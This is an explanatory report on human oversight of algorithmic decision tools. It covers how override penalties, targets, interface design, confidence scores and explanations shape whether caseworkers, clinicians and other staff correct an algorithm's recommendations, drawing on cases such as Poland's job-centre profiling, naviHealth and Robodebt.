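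The office therefore has to decide what caseworkers should do with the extra time. Opening the bank statements and working out the applicant's income gives them a new reason to disagree, whereas rereading the recommendation does not. Swaroop and colleagues' exploratory results suggest that it also helps to choose which people to slow down and on which cases. Under time pressure, participants who tended to over-rely on the AI got 55% on hard puzzles when they saw its answer first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. On easy puzzles, answering first took them longer but did not make them more accurate.

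## Giving the user authority to depart from the recommendation

A caseworker may work out an applicant's income from the bank statements, conclude that the tool is wrong to recommend refusal, and still sign the refusal. Even if the office's rules allow caseworkers to override any recommendation, agreeing is easier when an override means filling in an extra form, talking to the manager and taking sole responsibility for any mistake. This applies even to a caseworker with plenty of time.

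The EDPS says people often wrongly assume that users always keep meaningful authority to override a recommendation. Users may hesitate to override it because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct, or because they feel unqualified to challenge a system that works with specialised data.

### How overriding becomes expensive

The simplest way to discourage overrides is to require paperwork only when users reject a recommendation. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends what officials should do in immigration enforcement cases. In November 2024, the Guardian reported on documents about the tool that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained under freedom of information law. According to the training manual, officials can accept a recommendation by clicking one button, but must tick boxes and write an explanation to reject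 it. The Home Office responded that the tool follows fixed rules to help staff prioritise work and that a caseworker reviews every recommendation individually. The manual does not show how often officials reject recommendations.

People may still override a recommendation when only overriding requires a reason. The Kentucky judges departed from the recommendation more often than not even then, and the Allegheny County screeners departed from wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval. How much the requirement deters people seems to depend on how long the explanation must be, who reads it and what that person does next.

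Performance targets can indirectly discourage employees from overriding an algorithm. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two differed. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper review, partly because management's targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy. An employee who stopped to investigate a doubtful debt would have fallen behind on those targets.

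### Targets for agreeing with the algorithm

Employers can also tie staff targets directly to the algorithm's output. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, managed care for patients who went to a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how many days each patient would need. In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported, from internal documents, that naviHealth had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the projected days, down from 3% previously. Former employees told STAT that they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target, even when a patient was entitled to longer care.

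One percent of a 20-day stay is about five hours. If naviHealth measured the average across an employee's patients, the employee would have had to send others home earlier to let one patient stay three days longer. Either way, the employee would have had a personal reason to resist an extension, whatever the patient's condition.

UnitedHealth replied that it does not use nH Predict to decide on coverage. It said that the tool is a guide for telling families and care providers what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The company thus described its formal decision process, but did not say how the target affected the employees who dealt with patients and prepared their cases.

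The same month, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to go ahead. The ruling concerned which claims the court could hear, not whether the algorithm had replaced doctors' judgement.

### The recommendation as a costly default

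McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model these pressures mathematically. The user in their model chooses between a safe action and a risky one without being certain which is right. For a judge, jail is the safe choice and release the risky one. In the benefits office, refusing can count as safe and granting as risky, because a wrong grant pays money to someone who does not qualify.

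The caseworker's choice depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the probability, in the caseworker's own view, that the applicant does not qualify. It already takes the recommendation into account.
- *c₁* is the cost of refusing someone who qualifies.
- *c₂* is the cost of granting a benefit to someone who does not.
- *d* is the extra cost to the caseworker of a wrong grant when the tool had recommended refusal.

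Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c₁*, and granting against the recommendation has an expected cost of *p* × (*c₂* + *d*). The caseworker therefore grants the benefit only if

*p ≤ c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + d)*

If overriding has no personal downside for the caseworker, *d* is zero and the formula gives the cut-off that the office would want. As *d* grows, the cut-off falls, and the caseworker must be more certain before granting.

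The caseworker from the previous section read the bank statements in full and arrived at odds of 20 to 9 in favour of granting, a 69% chance that the applicant qualifies, so *p* is 0.31. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, with a loss of 1 each, and there is no penalty for overriding, the cut-off is 0.5 and the caseworker grants the benefit. If a wrong override also leads to an audit and a poor appraisal, which add a loss of 3 for the caseworker, the cut-off falls to 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. Refusing then has an expected loss of 0.69 and granting one of 0.31 × 4 = 1.24, so the caseworker refuses the applicant despite believing that the applicant probably qualifies.

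A course on the tool's weaknesses would not change the caseworker's decision, because automation bias is not the cause. More time would change it only if it made the caseworker at least 80% sure.

#### Blame and paperwork work differently

In the model, users favour the recommendation because they lose more from an error if they have departed from it. If the office punished mistaken acceptances as severely as mistaken overrides, the caseworker would lose 4 from either kind of mistake, the cut-off would return to 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5, and the caseworker would grant the benefit. This may help resolve the disagreement over whether liability makes users careful or submissive, because liability moves the cut-off when it applies only to overrides but not when it applies equally to both choices.

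McLaughlin and Spiess attach the extra penalty only to overrides that turn out to be wrong. A compulsory form adds time and trouble to every override, including the right ones, but this burden is easy to add to the calculation. The caseworker in the example expects granting to be better than refusing by 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38, so a form with a burden above 0.38 prevents the override. A caseworker who is certain that the tool is wrong expects to make no mistake, so blame for mistakes cannot deter them, but a form with a burden above 1 will still lead them to accept the recommendation.

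The model also allows for a penalty on users who choose the safe action when the tool recommends the risky one. This resembles Albright's explanation of the Kentucky results, that a recommendation to release protected judges from blame if the defendant committed another crime.

#### What the extra cost does to decisions

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger penalty makes users follow the recommendation at least as often and makes decisions no better, and generally worse. Decisions get worse because the user's own knowledge no longer affects them. The harm tends to be greater in difficult cases, where the user cannot be sure of being right.

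They illustrate this with a case in which the user sees one number between 0 and 1 and the machine uses another. The outcome is bad if the two add up to at least 1, and the machine recommends the safe action whenever its own number is above one half. If both kinds of error carry a loss of 1, a user who decides alone is wrong 25% of the time. The recommendation reduces this to 12.5%. With an additional penalty of 3 for wrongly overriding a safe recommendation, the user follows such recommendations 90% of the time instead of 75%, and the error rate rises to 14.75%.

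The assisted user still does much better than the unassisted one here, because the recommendation draws on information the user lacks. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that a recommendation can be worse than none. Suppose caseworkers working alone would make 180 wrong decisions in 1,000, a tool would make 250, and the penalty for overriding it is so heavy that nobody does. Installing the tool would add 70 errors, many of which the caseworkers could have avoided.

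One remedy in the model is to adjust the recommendations, either by issuing less often the one that users are afraid to override or by withholding advice when the algorithm is unsure. Another is to reduce the penalty for a failed override. McLaughlin and Spiess trace this penalty partly to institutional pressures, such as audits and public criticism, which a manager can do something about. That may not be enough, because they also trace it to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. A user who treats the recommendation as the normal choice may regret a failed override more than a failed acceptance, even in an office that punishes neither.

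### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a tool that combined several of these pressures. The Ministry of Labour introduced it after a period of high unemployment, when there was not enough money to help everyone. The software sorted each unemployed person into one of three "profiles", which determined what help they could apply for.

The questionnaire had 24 questions. The software answered eight from existing records, such as age, sex and education, and an employee called a client counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. Each answer scored from 0 to 8 points, and a higher total meant lower presumed employability. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, every woman automatically received one point. Someone who had registered mainly to obtain health insurance received four.

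People in the first profile supposedly needed little help, and those in the second could apply for the widest range of training, subsidies and placements. People in the third, roughly a third of the unemployed, were excluded from most programmes. In theory they could use special programmes instead, but job centres rarely ran any. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that the exclusion may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. Nobody could appeal against their profile. The one advantage of the third profile was that people in it kept their free health insurance without having to look for work.

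#### The right to change a profile

The counsellor had the final say and could accept the proposed profile without explanation, but had to type a justification to change it. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe a green on-screen warning that reminded counsellors that the system registered all changes. The ministry could inspect these changes.

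This monitoring was particularly important in Poland because local governments ran the job centres and the ministry could not simply give them orders. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) explains that the ministry could influence them indirectly, by initiating legislation or developing their software. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, which in effect withdrew a power that counsellors had by law.

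Counsellors also had little time for each case. In 2014 each counsellor had an average of 234 unemployed people, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes. Typing a justification would have used up much of the time for the next person. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives lack of time as the main reason why staff seldom changed a profile, followed by fear of repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

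Counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles in the ministry's early figures, though almost half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed at least one, so many knew how to do it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur give a higher but still low figure, below 4%, from later research.

There is little reason to think that the tool was right often enough to explain an override rate of only 0.58%. The ministry had adjusted the scoring to divide the unemployed in fixed proportions, at first 20% in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. It later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, a change it estimated affected hundreds of thousands of people. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that no statistical analysis had linked the profiles to what people needed or to their chances of finding work. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work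 and 80% wanted the system changed.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to correct it, so trust in the computer does not explain the low rate well either. They attribute the reluctance to policy, the way the offices worked and counsellors' other ways of influencing the result. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, adds that the staff's professionalism and the technology itself shaped their oversight. The Polish evidence does not isolate the effect of the typed justification, because most counsellors faced it together with the workload and the managers.

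#### Changing the answers instead of the result

Counsellors who wanted a different profile could choose different answers. The unemployed person did not see the questionnaire, and the ministry advised counsellors to keep it hidden. One question asked what made it difficult to take up work and offered 22 answers, none of which was homelessness or a criminal record. Some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" for a homeless person. The software did not record such answers as an override, even if the counsellor had picked them to get a particular profile.

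Bank employees have done something similar. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) cites a case study by Strich and colleagues of loan officers whose main job had become entering data into an AI system and passing on its decision. The officers began to manipulate the data to regain some control. This may help individual applicants, but it leaves the organisation with false records, so nobody can use them to learn where the tool goes wrong.

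Practice also differed between job centres, although the ministry had introduced profiling partly to make decisions uniform across the country. AlgorithmWatch reported that the computer's result determined the decision in many areas, while elsewhere it was one part of a broader assessment, and that some counsellors adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted.

#### How it ended

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, took the ministry to court for keeping the scoring rules secret and won in 2016. Poland's Supreme Audit Office later found the exclusion of the third profile discriminatory. The Human Rights Commissioner referred the system to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in a statute what data the tool could use, instead of leaving this to a ministerial regulation. The government ended the profiling in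 2019.

The Tribunal objected to the legal basis for the data. It did not rule that counsellors had lacked real authority to depart from the recommendation. A government could have met the objection by putting the same list of data into a statute, without making it any easier for counsellors to override the recommendation.

### Who gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

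In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. American accident investigators found that her distraction had kept her from reacting in time, and that Uber had not done enough to ensure that its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some of the blame, but people predictably fail at jobs that consist of watching a machine in which they rarely have to intervene.

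In Elish's examples, people are blamed for failing to intervene, and fear of such blame should make users more willing to override. In an office, however, fear of blame often makes them less willing, because a caseworker who follows a mistaken recommendation can blame the tool, whereas one who overrides a correct recommendation made the mistake alone. To keep staff from becoming scapegoats, the EDPS recommends that organisations look for the causes of failures in the design of the tool, the alerts and the procedures. In the model, this reduces the extra penalty for overriding only if the organisation treats failed overrides the same way.

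### When users have only one option

An organisation could prevent overrides that worsen results by not allowing any. Faas and colleagues tested the effect of restricting people's choices in an online experiment with 274 participants who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone had problems such as strong wind or a low battery. Six possible actions appeared at the end of each video, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one. Depending on the group, the AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one.

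In the first nine rounds, an action that would save the drone was always available, so participants with only one option had a perfect AI choosing for them. They made better and faster decisions than those with more options. Having two or four options instead of six made no significant difference to accuracy. But participants with one option felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful, and the effect grew over the ten rounds.

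Among participants who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous performed better. This could mean that autonomy improves performance, or that people who keep saving the drone feel more in control. The gain from having a single option depended entirely on the AI being right, because if it had greyed out the correct action, even an expert could not have saved the drone. Participants could reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, and rejecting could not solve the drone's problem.

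*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) used the same experiment to study responsibility. In the tenth round, every action led to a crash. Participants with one option felt less morally responsible for it than the others. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood the situation less well. Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six.

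It is less clear whether the responsibility moved elsewhere. The summary of the 2026 paper reports that participants' judgements of the AI and its developer did not differ between groups, but its results show that judgements of the AI differed significantly between people with one option and people with six. The experiment involved members of the public and an imaginary drone, and a nurse or caseworker with years of training might feel responsible however many options they had.

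Many organisations keep a person in the process so that someone takes responsibility. If that person can only confirm the recommendation, the organisation may still be able to name them in a report, but they are less likely to feel responsible for the result. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn against adding a second option just for show and ask whether human oversight makes sense where performance improves only when people have no choice.

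### When discretion makes decisions worse

McLaughlin and Spiess assume that, apart from wanting to avoid the penalty for overriding the recommendation, the user wants the same outcome as the organisation. On that assumption, any extra penalty is harmful. In practice, a user may be prejudiced, overconfident or too fond of a particular candidate, and then a penalty that discourages overrides could improve decisions.

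In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, which people often leave after a few months. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could make exceptions and hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer. Managers who made more exceptions hired employees who left sooner.

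Such managers might have had worse applicants to choose from. The researchers therefore looked at green candidates whom a manager had passed over and hired later. These candidates stayed longer than the yellow ones the manager had preferred. The managers had information that the test lacked, but on average their exceptions did not improve on its ranking. Length of employment is only one measure of a good hire, though it mattered a great deal to these firms.

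In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, summarised by the EDPS, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) tested 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received an AI system's recommendations and others did not. One version of the AI was designed to reduce bias and another was not. The professionals did not tend to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, so their freedom to disagree did not filter out discrimination.

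The study also included interviews and workshops, which showed that employees tended to put their company's stated or implied interests ahead of fairness. Removing every penalty for overriding recommendations may therefore do little to reduce biased decisions if staff believe the company benefits from them.

In the Polish job centres, discretion could also work against unemployed people. One counsellor described making sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile, whatever their score, although that profile excluded them from most help. The ministry's handbook encouraged counsellors to be suspicious, telling them they could change a profile if a person's attitude seemed to contradict their answers. Interviews lasted about five minutes, so a higher override rate might have meant more decisions based on first impressions.

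Wider authority is therefore most valuable where users have relevant information that the tool lacks, have time to consider it and want what the decision is meant to achieve. An organisation can check whether this is true of its own users by comparing the wrong recommendations they correct with the right ones they change for the worse. The firms in the hiring study would have had good reason to limit exceptions. A caseworker who has an up-to-date bank statement, when the tool has relied on an outdated tax record, should be able to override the recommendation without asking anyone.

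### What a manager can change

The manager of the benefits office can reduce the cost of overriding without changing the software's predictions:

| Change | What it removes | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the same explanation whether the caseworker accepts or overrides | Extra work for those who disagree | Overrides take about as long to record as acceptances |
| Drop targets for agreement, and assess caseworkers on a sample of both accepted and overridden files | A personal reason to agree | Appraisals no longer mention override rates, and override rates no longer predict ratings |
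| Put in writing that the office stands behind careful overrides, and investigate mistaken acceptances in the same way | Unequal blame | Reviews of errors cover both kinds of mistake |
| Let caseworkers override without prior approval, or set a short deadline for approval | Informal vetoes by supervisors | Override rates differ less between teams with similar cases |
| Add a field for facts that the form does not cover | The need to bend the answers | Fewer answers that contradict the file |

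If an explanation takes 30 seconds, asking for one in all 1,000 files, whether or not the caseworker follows the recommendation, uses 500 of the office's 9,000 minutes a week. The office could instead ask for one in a random tenth of the files, whatever the caseworker has decided, which would take 50 minutes. It would then lose some explanations of why caseworkers disagreed with the tool, which are useful for finding its faults. An optional comment box would recover part of that information without penalising anyone.

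Caseworkers also need to know when the office expects them to override the recommendation. Polish counsellors had little training and no clear guidelines on this. The EDPS recommends that training include examples of the system's failures and how to respond to them, since research suggests that experiencing failures during training reduces automation bias. The EDPS has also published a checklist for EU institutions on human intervention, which DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* describes as also useful for companies.

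To test whether the changes have worked, an outside researcher could take a random sample of files, ask caseworkers in confidence whether they thought each recommendation was right, and compare their answers with what they signed. This would show how often they sign decisions they disagree with. A rise in the override rate would not be enough evidence, because caseworkers might just be overriding more carelessly. Suppose that before the change they privately disagree with 20 of 200 recommendations but override only 10 of those. If they disagree with 20 of another 200 afterwards and override 18, overriding has become easier. If the gap stays the same, they probably do not believe the manager's assurances, or something else is holding them back.

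The office should then re-examine the additional overrides in the same way as its first 50. If caseworkers are 69% sure in such cases and judge their own certainty well, about seven in ten of the extra overrides will correct an error and three will create one, a net gain of four correct decisions. If a manager responded to the three mistakes by bringing back the compulsory form, the office would also lose the seven corrections.

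## Choosing what the user sees, and in what order

A caseworker who has time to review a file and is free to override the tool may still follow a bad recommendation because of how the screen presents it. A screen that opens with "refuse" could instead show the bank statements first, hold back the recommendation until the caseworker has recorded a view, or show a probability in place of the word. Every office makes these choices, even if it just accepts the supplier's default settings.

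The mammography experiment that the EDPS cites shows how much a suggestion can influence even specialists. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious such an image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

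| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Eleven of the 27 radiologists were classed as inexperienced, with an average of five months' practice, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. When the suggestions were right, the three experience groups did about equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not have told which of its radiologists would catch a wrong suggestion.

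The radiologists also misrated about a fifth of the images that came with a correct suggestion, so they were not simply copying. But every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how they would have rated the images without one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

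*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans that would later carry a false alarm as unremarkable. When the false alarm was shown, they rated only 23% as unremarkable. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both with and without the false alarm. Each percentage is based on just 30 readings, which is too few to conclude that false alarms don't influence experts.

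According to RSNA, the North American radiologists' society, Dratsch's suggestions for reducing the bias include showing the probability of each output and teaching users how the system reaches its outputs. The mammography experiment tested neither, but other researchers have tested similar ideas.

### Making the user think before accepting an answer

*Cognitive forcing* means arranging a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) explains, checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three versions with AI advice:

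- Participants decided first, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
- Participants waited 30 seconds, while a message said that the AI was processing the image, before the suggestion appeared.
- Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. Some participants had no AI, and others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of its confidence.

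| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost by seeing a wrong suggestion. It made no significant difference over all the meals, which suggests that it reduced accuracy when the AI was right. Judging by the figures, accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to about 67%.

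For the benefits office, whose tool is right nine times in ten, that would add more errors than it removed. In 1,000 files, a gain of 19 percentage points on the 100 wrong recommendations would correct 19 decisions, while a loss of five points on the 900 right ones would introduce 45 errors. The five-point loss is too uncertain to assume the same figure for another task, but it is a reason to use forcing on the files where the tool is most likely to be wrong, as Buçinca and colleagues also recommend.

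Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ones that showed the suggestion immediately. They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but these differences could be due to chance. A clearer pattern was that people did best when the suggestion was wrong with the designs they liked and trusted least. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva expects professionals in medicine and law to accept such designs more readily than consumers will. Caseworkers cannot abandon a compulsory system, but they can type anything as their first answer to see the recommendation.

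Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefits varied with "need for cognition", meaning how much a person enjoys hard thinking. Participants in both the higher and lower halves became better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. Only the higher half also became significantly better at the whole task, including the choice of replacement, and they were the ones who liked forcing less than the simpler designs.

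The three versions did not produce significantly different results, so an office can choose among them on other grounds. A wait takes up working time that caseworkers may not spend thinking. A button adds almost no delay but does little if people click it as soon as the file opens. Deciding first takes longer, but it also gives the office the caseworkers' initial judgments, which it needs to measure the tool's influence.

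Later reviews give reasons for caution about forcing in general. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites evidence that forcing makes people rely less on AI but no better at judging when to rely on it. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites findings that forcing can worsen automation bias in some settings, and mentions physicians who tire of alerts.

### A category, a probability or a confidence score

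If the tool shows only the word "refuse", the caseworker can't tell whether it puts the chance that an applicant does not qualify at 51% or 97%. Showing the probability lets the caseworker see when a case is close. It also reveals that somebody chose the cutoff above which the tool recommends refusal, as the Kentucky legislature did for bail.

A probability is useful only if it is accurate. Of the files the tool marks as 90% certain, it should be right about nine in ten. Without correction, software's probabilities are often inaccurate. Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had to adjust their AI's confidence scores before using them in an experiment because the original scores matched its actual accuracy poorly.

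In one part of that experiment, people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. Working alone, people were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Nobody saw the answer without the confidence score, so it is unclear how much the score contributed.

Of the participants who mentioned using the score, 27% had set a threshold, typically between 80% and 90%, above which they tended to trust the AI. This is sensible when time is short, but it lets through mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. The reason it gives is that people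 could not tell right answers from wrong ones shown with the same confidence. A score is therefore more useful for choosing which files to read closely than for judging an individual file.

### Reasons that persuade and reasons users can check

Reasons meant to help users spot mistakes can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) studied this with 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists. The clinicians read short descriptions of imaginary patients with depression and chose an antidepressant for each. Five specialists had scored every drug for every patient, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst.

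Clinicians who decided without a recommendation scored 0.357 on average. A correct recommendation raised the average to 0.384, an increase that could be due to chance, while a wrong one lowered it to 0.299. Because clinicians received two correct recommendations for every wrong one, their overall average was almost identical with and without the tool.

The researchers also varied what accompanied the advice. With wrong advice, the scores were:

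| What clinicians saw with the wrong advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.298 |
| A statement that the advice was based on diagnosis codes | 0.311 |
| Prescribing rules relevant to the patient | 0.327 |
| Four highlighted facts from the patient's history | 0.262 |

Only the last score was significantly below the 0.357 that clinicians scored on their own. It came from the kind of explanation that takes the least effort to read, and many products offer something similar. The differences between the four explanation conditions were not significant, so the experiment does not show that the highlighted facts did more harm than no explanation. But they clearly did not protect the clinicians from the wrong advice. The clinicians were about as confident in their choices after wrong advice as after right advice.

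Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% among those not at all familiar with it. Greater familiarity was also associated with slightly less accurate choices. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that training that merely makes users more sceptical could lead them to reject good advice as well as bad.

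#### When explanations reduce reliance

Bansal and colleagues found much the same with members of the public. Their participants judged beer and book reviews and answered questions from an American law school admission test. In some groups, the AI highlighted the words behind its answer or gave a short argument for it. These explanations did not significantly improve accuracy more than the confidence score alone did, even when a person had written them. For the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

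Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, obtained a better result with mazes. In experiments with 731 people, an AI suggested which of four exits was the real one and was right 80% of the time. Highlighting the AI's route made people accept fewer wrong exits on the largest mazes, but made no clear difference on small and medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help.

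Their explanation is that people weigh up effort. Tracing a route through a large maze by eye is tedious, so people are tempted to accept the suggestion. A highlighted route is much easier to check, because a wrong route has to cross a wall, while written directions leave most of the work to the user. In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version seem to have stopped accepting wrong exits altogether.

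The two sets of results are consistent if an explanation's effect depends on whether it exposes the mistake. A route through a wall is visibly wrong. But a highlighted sentence of praise in a beer review is still praise even if the review is negative overall, so checking the highlight does not reveal the error. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* supports this reading. Its participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar, and in both tasks people can check a proposed answer themselves. Partial explanations made them less likely to accept wrong suggestions, and full explanations reduced acceptance further.

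Mazes make explanations look more useful than they are, though, because the researchers made sure that every wrong route visibly crossed a wall. In the benefits office, the explanation "income above the limit" only restates the refusal. Showing the income figure and its date next to last month's bank statement would let the caseworker see that the tax record is out of date.

#### Language models

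Language models can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer, whether or not the explanation reflects how they reached that answer. Palod and colleagues showed 125 people eight of a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong. The participants had finished high school and knew enough to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem themselves.

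The paper's figures imply that people who saw only the answer accepted about 54% of wrong answers. Those who also saw an argument for the answer accepted about 58%, and those who saw arguments for and against it accepted about 47%. Each group had only 25 people, so these differences may be due to chance.

Another group saw the model's "reasoning trace", the text it generates before answering. Palod and colleagues call such traces persuasive but not informative, which seems too harsh. The traces raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 76% and left acceptance of wrong ones roughly unchanged. Overall, people who saw them judged as accurately as those who saw both sides of the argument.

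Arguments on both sides may give users a reason to doubt the AI's answer, but users still have to work out what is true. Bansal and colleagues highlighted the evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

Showing the source material looks more promising. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer. People who saw the paragraphs worked faster than those who had the full article and were about as accurate. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them noticed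 fewer errors. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so a model told to look for mistakes might have helped more.

The research summary in *PaperTrail* (2026) similarly reports that explanations tend to increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources that users can verify reduce reliance on wrong ones. For complicated answers, Irons and colleagues suggest sending people to the whole document. A caseworker who sees only three paragraphs chosen by software depends on the software to choose the right ones.

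### What the form lets the user say

A form can limit a decision without recommending anything. In the United States, examiners who make the initial decision on a disability claim must use the Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). It leads them through the five steps the regulations prescribe and turns their entries into a standard explanation of the decision. If the claimant appeals, that explanation is a key part of what judges see.

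Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes how the agency changed its software in version 9.0 so that examiners could no longer base a decision on Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 by mistake. The regulation stayed the same. Examiners saw no instruction on the screen to grant or refuse a claim, but they could no longer use that rule to decide one, and judges could not tell from the explanation that the software had prevented this.

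Talbert argues that such changes can amount to new rules, which American agencies must usually announce and open to public comment. The agency said this change was meant to prevent inadvertent use of the rule, so it may have stopped a real mistake. But an examiner who thought the rule properly applied to an unusual claim could not have recorded that reasoning in the form. Talbert does not say how many decisions the change affected.

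Removing a possible recommendation altogether has a more obvious effect. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used a risk tool that could recommend releasing a detained person. The agency later removed that recommendation, and one study that Talbert cites estimated that this halved the number of releases.

Before installing a form, the benefits office can look for such gaps by listing every outcome and every ground the law allows, then trying to complete a test case for each. The form also needs a way to ask the applicant for a document and postpone the decision, because a caseworker who can only grant or refuse has to guess when evidence is missing. In the drone experiment, people who had only one option felt less responsible for the result.

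### How much users should organise their own work

Designers also have to decide how much freedom users have to choose when to do something (*timing autonomy*) and how to do it (*method autonomy*) as they work through their cases. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* explored both in workshops with 12 people who had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started by regrading everything, which they later considered inefficient.

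Participants then designed their own screens on paper. They added filters to focus on, for instance, students who had narrowly failed. Two of the four groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each mark, because these would have drawn them back into grading every test. One group wanted the freedom to correct marks at any time but gave it up to keep their role clear.

This design suits people who supervise a system by checking a selection of its results. It would be a mistake in the benefits office if the law requires a person to decide each claim. The workshops did not test whether the new screens would help anyone find more errors.

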